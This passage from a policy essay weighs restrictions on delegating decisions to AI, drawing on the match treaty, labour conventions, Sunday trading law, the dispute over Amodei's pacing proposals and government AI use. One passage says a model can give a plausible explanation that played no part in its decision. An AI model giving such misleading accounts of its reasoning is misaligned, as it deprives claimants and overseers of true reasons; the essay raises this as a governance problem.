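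## Restricting delegation when other countries do not

Careful human review is easier to require when every competitor has to pay for it. American health insurers compete with one another under the same law, but a maker of industrial pumps competes with factories abroad, and an army competes with foreign armies.

Kulveit and colleagues think a restriction can achieve only so much when other countries do not adopt it. Restrictions usually mean giving up something of value, and the more valuable it is, the stronger the motive to evade them. If only some countries accept them, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", though these could be a step towards something more robust. In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, called red tape "basically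 doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term", and thought its success depended on finding barriers that are easy to recognise, useful and feasible.

Governments had the same fear of foreign competition when they negotiated over poisonous matches in 1906 and the eight-hour day in 1919. They solved the problem for matches but mostly failed to solve it for the eight-hour day.

### Matches that poisoned their makers

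Matches made with white phosphorus would light on any rough surface, but the fumes rotted the jawbones of the workers who made them, and surgeons sometimes had to remove a whole jaw. The American Bureau of Labor (1910) investigated 15 of the country's 16 match factories and found that 65 per cent of their 3,591 workers breathed the fumes. Some manufacturers claimed the disease had not been serious for twenty years, but the Bureau's investigator soon found records of more than 100 cases.

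A harmless substitute for white phosphorus in matches already existed, and the president of one company put the extra cost at less than 5 per cent. His company had sold thousands of boxes of the safe matches, but customers who did not know about the danger had no reason to pay more, so it went back to white phosphorus. The firm that owned the American patent on the substitute offered to share it on equal terms if the law banned white phosphorus, and two other large manufacturers said they would gladly obey a uniform law. These firms would not switch alone but would accept a rule for everyone, which the drafter's checklist gives as the first sign of a trap.

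European governments began by regulating the match factories. They required ventilation, dental inspections and mouthwash, but workers still fell ill. Finland banned white phosphorus in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, without waiting for other countries. The French state owned the country's match industry and had to pay for its poisoned workers. It banned white phosphorus in 1897, after discovering a substitute. Countries with a large export trade were more reluctant. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would adopt one. Sweden banned the sale of poisonous matches at home but let its factories keep making them for export.

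A conference at Berne in 1905 agreed to ban white phosphorus matches, but only if all the countries there and Japan assented, according to a member of Parliament quoted in Hansard (1905). The treaty that seven European states signed in September 1906 dropped this condition. It committed each party to forbid the manufacture, import and sale of the matches (*Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention*, UK Treaty Series, 1909). The import ban made Japan's membership much less important, because Japanese factories could no longer undercut the members in their home markets. The treaty created no inspectors or penalties. Each state enforced it at home and sent the others its laws and reports on how it applied them.

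Britain refused to sign in 1906 and tried to write stricter regulations instead, but found they would cost the trade too much. It changed its mind after all the British manufacturers offered to accept a ban if Parliament also stopped imports (Hansard, 1908). In 1907 Britain had imported about 4 million gross of boxes of matches other than safety matches, most of them probably made with white phosphorus. The firms that held patents on the substitute agreed to license them to the others for a nominal fee.

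In the debate recorded in Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*, the Earl of Ronaldshay doubted that Britain needed the law, because nine of the ten factories using white phosphorus had reported no cases of the disease for five years. The home secretary, Herbert Gladstone, replied that only constant watchfulness had kept the disease away, and that preventing even one case would justify a law that involved no trouble or expense. His argument supports only inexpensive restrictions.

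### The American tax

In the United States, each state feared that its match factories would move to a neighbouring state if it acted first. Congress could not ban the manufacture directly, because the Supreme Court did not yet let it regulate production within a state. But Congress could levy taxes.

U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set the tax at two cents per hundred matches, or $2.88 on a case of 14,400. Since safe matches cost less than 5 per cent more to make, poisonous ones could have stayed cheaper only if a case cost more than about $57 to make. The Act also banned imports from January 1913 and required every shipment of foreign matches to carry a certificate from the producing country's government. After 1 January 1914 it banned exports too, closing the loophole Sweden had left open.

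Ten countries had ratified the Berne treaty by the First World War, and 13 more followed after a 1919 international labour conference urged them to, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). Japan, India and China were among them. Sweden's export trade shrank in the meantime. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, reports that its phosphorus match factories employed about 1,200 people in 1906–10 and about 600 in 1911–15, while the rest of the Swedish match industry grew. The import bans probably contributed to the decline. Sweden banned the manufacture of phosphorus matches in 1920.

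But the treaty covered only matches. Ward found three American firms still using white phosphorus in fireworks, some of which looked like sweets and killed children who ate them. One firm wrote that it wanted to stop but felt compelled to continue until its competitors stopped too.

### The eight-hour day

In 1919 a labour conference in Washington adopted a convention limiting industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. The vote was 82 to 2, according to Hansard's *Eight Hours Convention*. The vote bound no country, because each still had to ratify the convention, and by June 1924 only Czechoslovakia, India, Greece, Romania and Bulgaria had done so.

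Other governments gave their reasons for waiting in replies summarised by Hansard (1924). The Dutch parliament had approved the convention, but the government would ratify it only when it was certain that particular competitors would too. Belgium was waiting for the great powers that competed with it, and Finland noted that Sweden had not ratified. Switzerland, by contrast, was waiting because its voters had just approved their own eight-hour laws, and the government did not want to ask them to change these to fit the convention.

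In 1926 the labour ministers of Britain, France, Belgium, Germany and Italy met in London and agreed on what the convention meant. Even so, Britain and Germany had still not ratified it by March 1938, and neither had Japan or the United States. Hansard (1938) lists 18 countries that had ratified outright and four that had done so conditionally:

| Country | When its ratification would take effect |
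|---|---|
| France | When Germany and Britain ratified |
| Italy | When Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland ratified |
| Austria | When Europe's chief industrial states and Austria's trading neighbours ratified |
| Latvia | When any three of the chief industrial states ratified |

Conditions like these protect a country from being the only one to restrain itself, but Italy's also gave each of five countries a veto. If each of the five independently has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all five ratify is $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent, whereas the chance that at least three do is about 94 per cent. In practice the decisions were not independent, because some of these countries were waiting for one another, which made a long list of named countries even riskier. A legislature that wants a restriction on AI to begin only when rivals follow should use a condition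 like Latvia's.

Shortening hours also cost more than switching to safe matches. A factory that cuts its week from 54 hours to 48 without lowering weekly pay spends 12.5 per cent more on wages per item if output per hour stays the same. Output per hour may rise, as Robert Gardner found in his Preston mills, but a government could not count on it. Breaches were also harder to detect, because a customs laboratory can test matches for white phosphorus but can't tell from cloth how long the weaver worked.

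Countries shortened the working day through their own laws even though the convention failed. Belgium, Finland and Switzerland already had eight-hour laws when they declined to ratify it. They seem to have worried less about shorter hours than about promising not to lengthen them while competitors still could.

### Europe's 48-hour week

Since 1993, the European Union's working time directive has limited employees to an average of 48 hours a week, including overtime, and the EU's court can rule against a government that fails to apply the limit. But the directive lets each country allow individual workers to opt out, a concession made largely for Britain. An employer needs the worker's agreement and may not punish her for refusing.

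About a third of British employees had signed an opt-out by the early 2000s, although only about one in six worked more than 48 hours. Employers evidently collected signatures in case they needed them. The European Commission found that workers often signed the opt-out together with their employment contract, when it is hardest to refuse. In 2000 Britain was the only country that used the opt-out. By 2010, 16 of the 27 member states did, and 11 of these limited it to certain jobs, mainly ones with a lot of on-call work. Many introduced it after the EU's court ruled that the hours doctors spend on call at a hospital count as working time, which made the limit much more expensive for hospitals.

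This record supports the prediction that people will look for ways around a limit as its cost rises. The opt-out respected dissenters and made the directive easier for Britain to accept. But someone who wants a 48-hour week may lose a promotion to a colleague who signs the opt-out. An AI treaty that let governments opt out whenever compliance became expensive would have a similar weakness. It would be safer to list the exempt activities in advance and give each exemption an end date.

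### Where AI delegation fits

| | Cost of obeying | Substitute | Can outsiders see a breach? | Penalty in trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus matches | Under 5 per cent | Safe matches | Yes, by testing a match | Members banned imports |
| 48-hour convention | Perhaps 12.5 per cent in wages | None, unless output per hour rose | Only by inspecting factories | None |
| AI refusing benefit claims | Officials' time | Officials who use AI for research | Partly, from letters, logs and payrolls | None needed |
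| AI running export factories | Could grow as AI improves | Managers who use AI as an adviser | Not from the product | Hard to apply |
| AI choosing military targets | Possibly a lost battle | A human operator, who is slower | Hardly ever | None, short of sanctions |

Reserving a routine decision for humans costs at most the value of the human's time, provided software would decide no better. Suppose an official spends €25 worth of her time on a claim that software could decide equally well for €5. The rule then costs €20 per claim, and if the software becomes free, the cost reaches its maximum of €25. The incentive to evade the rule therefore need not keep growing as AI gets cheaper, though it will grow if the software also becomes much more accurate than the official.

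In a contest there is no such ceiling, because the loser can lose everything. If a rival's AI designs a better engine every month, a firm that relies on human engineers may lose all its customers, even if it pays those engineers very little. The prediction that limits will be temporary is much more convincing for contests than for benefit claims.

### What governments have agreed about AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case of two rivals agreeing to reserve a decision for humans, but they did not define control. A president who has four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have little more control than a Cigna doctor who signs insurance denials in batches. The promise may hold anyway, because neither leader gains much by delegating this decision to software.

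Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons and proceed by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further discussions, with Russia among the three opponents. A ban would be difficult to check because a software update could allow a drone that waits for a person's command to choose its own targets.

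Three initiatives followed in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use, which the UK Prime Minister's Office announced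 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Initiative | Who has joined | What binds them | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Nothing in law | Through spies or leaks, or too late |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | More than 120 countries belong to the treaty behind the talks | The existing laws of war, but no treaty specifically on these weapons | From captured weapons or their logs |
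| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary promises with no deadlines or common risk limits | From employees, journalists or a visible accident |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet; Britain will seek support as president of the G20 in 2027 | Nothing yet | Through the independent checks it proposes |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Through the independent oversight it proposes |

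None of these has anything like the import ban in the match treaty, which protected countries that obeyed the treaty from those that did not. The Paris Call also deals with a different problem, since a country could keep every promise in it and still let software reject all its disability claims.

Even a treaty that ended competition between countries would not remove every pressure to delegate. Douglas warns that readers who see gradual disempowerment as only a problem of competition may think that controlling competition would fully solve it. Without foreign rivals, officials would still compete for favour and parties would still compete for votes, and citizens might hand over decisions simply because it is pleasant.

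### Where a country can act alone

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense for weapons but little sense for benefit claims, because a claimant cannot take her case to another country's ministry. Courts, elections, policing and public schools don't face foreign competition for their work either.

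A country can also often regulate private services even if other countries do not, provided that the rule applies to everyone who sells there. In Arizona, a doctor must make any decision to refuse coverage on medical grounds, wherever the insurer has its headquarters or computers. Much like the ban on imported matches, this rule prevents outside insurers from gaining customers in the state by ignoring it. Patients also receive the refusals in Arizona, where inspectors can ask who made them.

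If a country's agencies and insurers refuse a million claims a year, and reviewing each refusal takes half an hour at €50 an hour, proper review costs €25 million a year. A rich country can spend that much without weakening its economy or falling behind in trade or defence.

Whether exporters can stay competitive under a restriction depends on how much it costs them. The rule on dismissals discussed earlier would cost a firm about €7.50 per employee each year, too little for foreign customers to notice. A rule that people must approve every production decision could make exporting unprofitable. Suppose a pump costs €100 to make under that rule and sells for €105. If a foreign factory run by AI makes the same pump for €90 and sells it for €95, the home firm would lose €5 on every pump by matching that price.

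A €10 charge on imported pumps would protect the firm at home but would not help its sales abroad. Customs officers would also have to know how the foreign factory reached its decisions. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement. It can do this because engineers can estimate how much carbon a tonne of steel releases, but nobody has a comparable measure of delegated judgement. A drafter should therefore not restrict delegation in the internal running of export industries until the main competitors agree to a limit, while still reserving for humans decisions about the people who work there.

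The armed forces also make many decisions that do not affect how well they fight. A ministry of defence can require a human to decide on pensions, discipline and dismissals, whatever other countries do. It can reserve some decisions about weapons for humans too. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and a country with missiles hidden at sea can take time over that decision. A ship's crew has only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so a country that insisted on human approval could lose a ship where an enemy using software would not.

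Proposals to slow AI development, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026, belong with weapons and exports, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. The narrower laws on benefit claims and dismissals don't need to wait for an international agreement, and could make one easier to reach. By 1910 Finland and Denmark had gone about 35 years without a case of phosphorus poisoning, and the Bureau of Labor used their record to argue for an American ban. A country that allows only humans to issue refusals, and publishes what this costs and how many errors it prevents, would give other governments similar evidence.

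## Keeping the restriction from serving incumbents or enlarging the state

A country that reserves decisions for humans without waiting for a treaty still has to watch who benefits from the law at home. Large firms may welcome a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A government may enforce limits on its citizens that it ignores in its own offices. A law can also stay in force for decades after most people stop wanting it.

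### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why campaigners and profiteers often support the same rule. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors were closed. The moral cause gives politicians a public reason for the rule, and well-organised groups that profit from it can supply the resources they need to get elected.

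Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review costly regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some regulated firms feared he would get the rules removed. He concluded that regulators try to minimise their own burdens, such as the risk of mistakes, the work of enforcement and complaints from legislators. Simple, uniform rules suit them and have "a false ring of fairness". A cap of 40 refusals a day is open to the same criticism.

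Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It is also easy to overuse, because almost every rule benefits some firm. American match companies gained when a tax removed their cheapest competitors, but the tax also protected workers from a jaw disease. So a drafter should ask whether people would want the rule even if no firm profited, and whether another version would protect them equally well with less advantage to incumbents.

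### A man walking in front of the engine

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a self-propelled road vehicle. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help with frightened horses. The speed limit was 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. According to The Independent, horse-carriage operators and railways had lobbied hard for the law. Railway directors held more than a hundred seats in the House of Commons for most of the following decade, so they were well placed to defend it.

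The rule made some sense for heavy steam engines on roads full of horses, but much less for the light cars that French and German engineers developed in the 1880s. At the old limit of 4 miles an hour, a 24-mile trip took a crew of three six hours, or 18 hours of work in total. At 14 miles an hour, the limit that replaced it, one driver could make the trip in about 1 hour and 43 minutes. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag in England and let the walker move closer to the vehicle, but still required a walker. It finally exempted vehicles under three tons in the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*. In 1903 it introduced registration and driving licences to address dangers that cars actually posed.

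American train crew rules have a similar history. From 1907 Arkansas required six people on long freight trains, including a fireman to tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives didn't need anyone to shovel coal, but railways were still fighting the requirement in 1968, when the Supreme Court left the matter to the legislature. In 2024 federal regulators required at least two people on most trains. Unions had campaigned for this since 2013, when an oil train left unattended by its lone driver ran away and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster, and the American regulator admitted in 2016 that it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were less safe. A second person may well help in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that help is worth a second wage on every train. A staged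 trial like Utah's could have produced some evidence.

The evidence on professional licensing is better but mixed. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that children's check-ups cost 3 to 16 per cent more in American states that restricted what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor, with no measurable gain in safety. But D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that deaths of mothers fell by roughly 7 per cent when states and cities began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century. Patients could not easily judge a midwife's training, and a bad midwife could kill them. A law that reserves insurance refusals for doctors should therefore rest on evidence that nurses would do worse. Otherwise it may mainly protect doctors' incomes.

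A restriction can also favour large firms by imposing fixed costs, which are the easiest advantage for them to disguise as a safety measure. An annual audit that costs €200,000 works out at 20 cents per refusal for an insurer that refuses a million claims a year, and €2,000 for one that refuses a hundred. A half-hour review costs either insurer €25 per refusal. Marvel's argument about steam and water mills shows that even a uniform limit can hurt some competitors more than others.

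### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

A current argument about the companies that build the most powerful AI models centres on fixed costs. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and a way to pace progress in general. The speed limit would restrict delegation by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

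David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers cannot. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

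Sacks had criticised an earlier draft bill, written by Anthropic and leaked in October, for where it set its threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill covered models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. That is about a hundredth of the figure that EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives for leading models. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $8 million today will cost $1 million in six years. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so part of the dispute is about scope.

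Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that would override state laws. Both criticisms could be right, because a large firm gains from rules that are expensive for its rivals and from rules that are easy on itself.

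The November essay differs from the draft on several of these points, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

| | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only through a federal court | The government could block a release or a training run through a defined administrative process |
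| Who tests | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the developer may pay | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
| State laws | Overrides some | Mostly leaves states free to go further |
| What triggers the limits | Computing used in training | For pacing, what the model can do |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes another passage saying that a company could obey the law and still be liable for harm. These terms are harder on Anthropic than the draft's, which is some evidence against the charge of capture, though not conclusive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and a limit on everyone's progress may help the leader stay ahead. Sacks's side also has interests, because investors in start-ups gain if start-ups escape the rules.

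According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks has also asked why the companies need the government's permission to slow down. They can slow down a little without it. Anthropic delayed one stage of training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September. But a company that waits alone for three months before each new model risks losing ground to competitors, much as a mill owner did by closing early, and Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply.

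A legislature can keep the rules and still reduce the advantage they give large firms. It could set developers' fees in proportion to revenue, test small developers' models at public expense, and have an agency choose each developer's evaluator. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence for the last idea. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work afterwards. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories then polluted less.

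### Sunday shopping

Even a rule that favours nobody can lose the public's support. The Shops Act 1950 banned most Sunday trading in England and Wales, with a list of exceptions that grew harder to defend. A shop could sell a magazine on Sunday but not a Bible. It could sell most hot takeaway food, but a fish and chip shop could not sell fish and chips.

By the 1980s do-it-yourself chains such as B&Q were opening on Sundays despite the ban. A store that makes £10,000 on a Sunday can treat a £2,500 fine as an expense. Local councils had a duty to enforce the law, but many did little. B&Q argued that the ban broke European trade rules. Until a ruling in 1992, a council that obtained a court order against a shop risked having to compensate it if that argument succeeded. A shop's chance of prosecution therefore depended on where it was. Large supermarkets also began opening on Sundays before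 Christmas 1991. The European court upheld the ban a year later, too late to make shops obey it again.

The government had tried to abolish the restrictions in 1986 and lost by 296 votes to 282, after churches and the shopworkers' union campaigned against the bill. In 1994 Parliament passed a compromise that lets shops larger than 280 square metres open for six hours on a Sunday, lets small shops open for as long as they like, and gives shopworkers a right to refuse Sunday work. The compromise has lasted, partly because it gave small shops an advantage that they have since lobbied to keep. In 2016 the House of Commons rejected a plan to let councils extend the hours.

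A law that is defied may still be worth keeping if the people it protects want it. Mill owners also evaded the factory laws, but Parliament was right to tighten them, since most of the workers Horner questioned preferred the shorter day. In the Sunday case, by contrast, the public filled the shops. If an agency secretly lets software refuse claims and claimants complain, the legislature should enforce the rule against it, but it should reconsider the rule if claimants themselves ask for the software because it is faster and treats them better.

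### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date makes a legislature reconsider a law even if nobody defies it. For the 2012 London Olympics, Parliament lifted the limits on large shops' opening hours for eight Sundays, after which the limits returned automatically.

Most expiry dates are less effective. The 1903 law on cars was due to end in 1906, but Parliament kept renewing it until 1930. Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham bombings in 1974, and versions of it lasted until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. Many American states regularly review whether professions still need licences, yet Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing one. Members of the profession attend these reviews, but customers usually don't because each would save only a few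 dollars if licensing ended. Yandle thought such rules usually end only when something else changes, such as technology, prices or public knowledge of the costs.

A review works better if the law defines success in advance. A rule on insurance refusals could expire after five years unless the legislature votes to renew it. Before the vote, an independent office would report the cost per refusal, the number of wrongful refusals prevented and the number of small insurers that left the market. The office should collect this information from the start, and it would need a comparison group, such as districts where the rule began later.

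Expiry is riskier for rules that protect people from the state. If gradual disempowerment is real, citizens may have less influence in ten years than they do now, and a government could remove a protection by failing to renew it. A sensible arrangement is for limits on private conduct to expire unless the legislature renews them, and for limits on government to stay in force until repealed. Both kinds need regular review.

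### When the state delegates

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on taxes and property depend on the state, and the same warning applies to restrictions on AI. Citizens who rely on a government to keep AI from displacing them need some reason to expect that it will keep wanting to. But Kulveit and colleagues also list several reasons why governments will want to replace people with AI. Rival states may gain power by doing so, software can run an administration faster and at lower cost, and AI officials may obey more predictably.

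They compare this future with states that live on oil revenue. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens, who then take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that earned its revenue from AI could depend on its citizens even less because it might not need many soldiers either. Security forces restrain a government partly because their members can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed.

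Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 officers to carry it out, and one in ten would refuse. The government would then have to deal with about a hundred people who know what it tried to do. If 20 operators could do the same job with machines, it would have to replace only about two. Human officers have carried out terrible orders, and engineers could build software that refuses unlawful ones, but whoever controls the software can change it, perhaps overnight.

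The dangerous combination is a law that stops citizens and firms from delegating while the police, the army and the ministries delegate freely. Several current rules exempt the security services:

| Rule | What it limits | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk uses of AI, and some banned practices | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes; police may use live face recognition in listed cases |
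| EU data protection rule on automated decisions | Serious decisions made by software alone | National security; police follow a separate directive that allows such decisions if a law provides safeguards |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | AI that affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence; states need not apply it to national security activities |
| White House memorandum on federal AI use (2025) | High-impact AI in federal agencies | National security systems; a president can also withdraw the whole memorandum |

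Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public register of military software would help an enemy. But rules can still apply to a system whose workings are secret. A court can hear evidence in private, and an intelligence service can keep a human in charge of decisions about citizens without publishing its methods.

### Binding the government's own use

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve important government AI systems, loosely as the Senate confirms senior officials. It argues that soldiers and civil servants check a president because their values and interests differ from the president's, and that AI could remove this check. A system that decides millions of claims can start work without the Senate vote that an assistant secretary needs. But a majority loyal to the president may approve anything, and a software update can turn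 an approved system into a different one. Approval should therefore end when the system or its use changes substantially, and systems that control the use of force could require a larger majority.

Administrative law has dealt with a related problem for a century, because legislatures delegate power to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from it for delegating AI governance to AI systems. American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and to say so clearly when it delegates major questions. Courts check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, even if they cannot judge the technical answer. People affected by a rule can comment before it takes effect.

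A benefits ministry could apply this to its own software. The legislature would state what the system may decide and what it may never decide. The ministry would publish a proposed version, let claimants' groups test it, and answer their objections. A refused claimant would receive the actual reasons for the decision. This is difficult because a model can write a plausible explanation that had no part in the result. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and suggests that research into how models reach their answers might eventually reveal more about them than courts can learn about human officials. Until then, a human official should be responsible for the stated reasons.

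According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei has also proposed restrictions on government, including limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protection, and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. That right would prevent an unfair contest between an agency with the best software and a claimant forbidden to use any. In the police and army, the legislature could reserve for humans the tasks of making arrests, using force against civilians and targeting individuals for surveillance. It should also require enough human staff to carry out these duties.

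### Could fear of AI justify watching everyone?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument for much stronger state powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn, one of which might be black, meaning that it lets small groups or individuals cause mass destruction. If a million people could each build such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be

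$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 63\%.$$

Police who stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would reduce this to about 1 per cent. Bostrom concluded that stabilising such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He described a device everyone would have to wear so officials could monitor them. He did not recommend building it now, and he recognised that a despot could misuse it.

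In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where attacks would land, for example by securing software. They warn that confining powerful AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The best reply is that some attacks, such as an engineered pandemic, might spread before any defence could work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to change society over decades. That now looks less certain, because Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Their warning about concentrated power does not depend on how fast AI advances.

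Bostrom's argument does not carry over to voluntary delegation. One successful attack with a black-ball weapon could be a catastrophe, so the police would have to stop nearly all such attacks. But a person who secretly lets a chatbot plan her life has almost no effect on anybody's influence over the state, and if an agency evades human review in one case in ten, the other nine claimants still get their review. A limit on delegation can therefore work despite a good deal of evasion, as the secret ballot did.

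Mass surveillance would also cause much of what the restriction is meant to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it pressured officials. A government that built such a system to enforce limits on AI would lose one of its last reasons to listen to the public.

### Warning signs

People who opposed a restriction from the start will call it authoritarian whatever happens, and its supporters may excuse almost anything. It therefore helps if both sides agree beforehand on signs that either can check against the five liberal tests.

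| Test | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| General rule, repealable by an accountable legislature | Ministers grant waivers to named firms, or renew the rule by decree | Publish every waiver with its reasons, and let it lapse unless the legislature confirms it |
| Targets acts, not opinions | Inspectors single out newspapers, campaigners or companies that criticise the rule | Have a court or an outside auditor compare critics' inspections with everyone else's |
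| No wider than needed, open to court review | The list of reserved decisions grows without evidence, or challenges take so long that winning is useless | Require evidence for each addition, and set a deadline for hearings |
| No general surveillance | Officials ask for private conversations or access to personal devices because evasion is common | Accept the evasion, or regulate the provider instead |
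| Binds the state too | Security bodies gain new exemptions, or ministries cut the staff who make reserved decisions | Suspend enforcement against citizens until the state complies |

The last remedy should not apply to protections that people need against powerful firms. It would be perverse to let insurers stop reviewing refusals because the police had broken a different rule. The remedy suits limits on what private individuals may do, because a government that wants to keep those limits would then have a reason to obey the limits on itself.

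A growing list of reserved decisions is a sign that can wait for the next review if elections are fair and courts can strike out the excess. Inspections aimed at critics and demands for private messages need an immediate response, because they make people afraid to use the review. The legislature should give the job of reporting all these signs to an office that neither enforces the rule nor depends on the ministry for its budget. Ordinary citizens should be able to bring complaints to that office.
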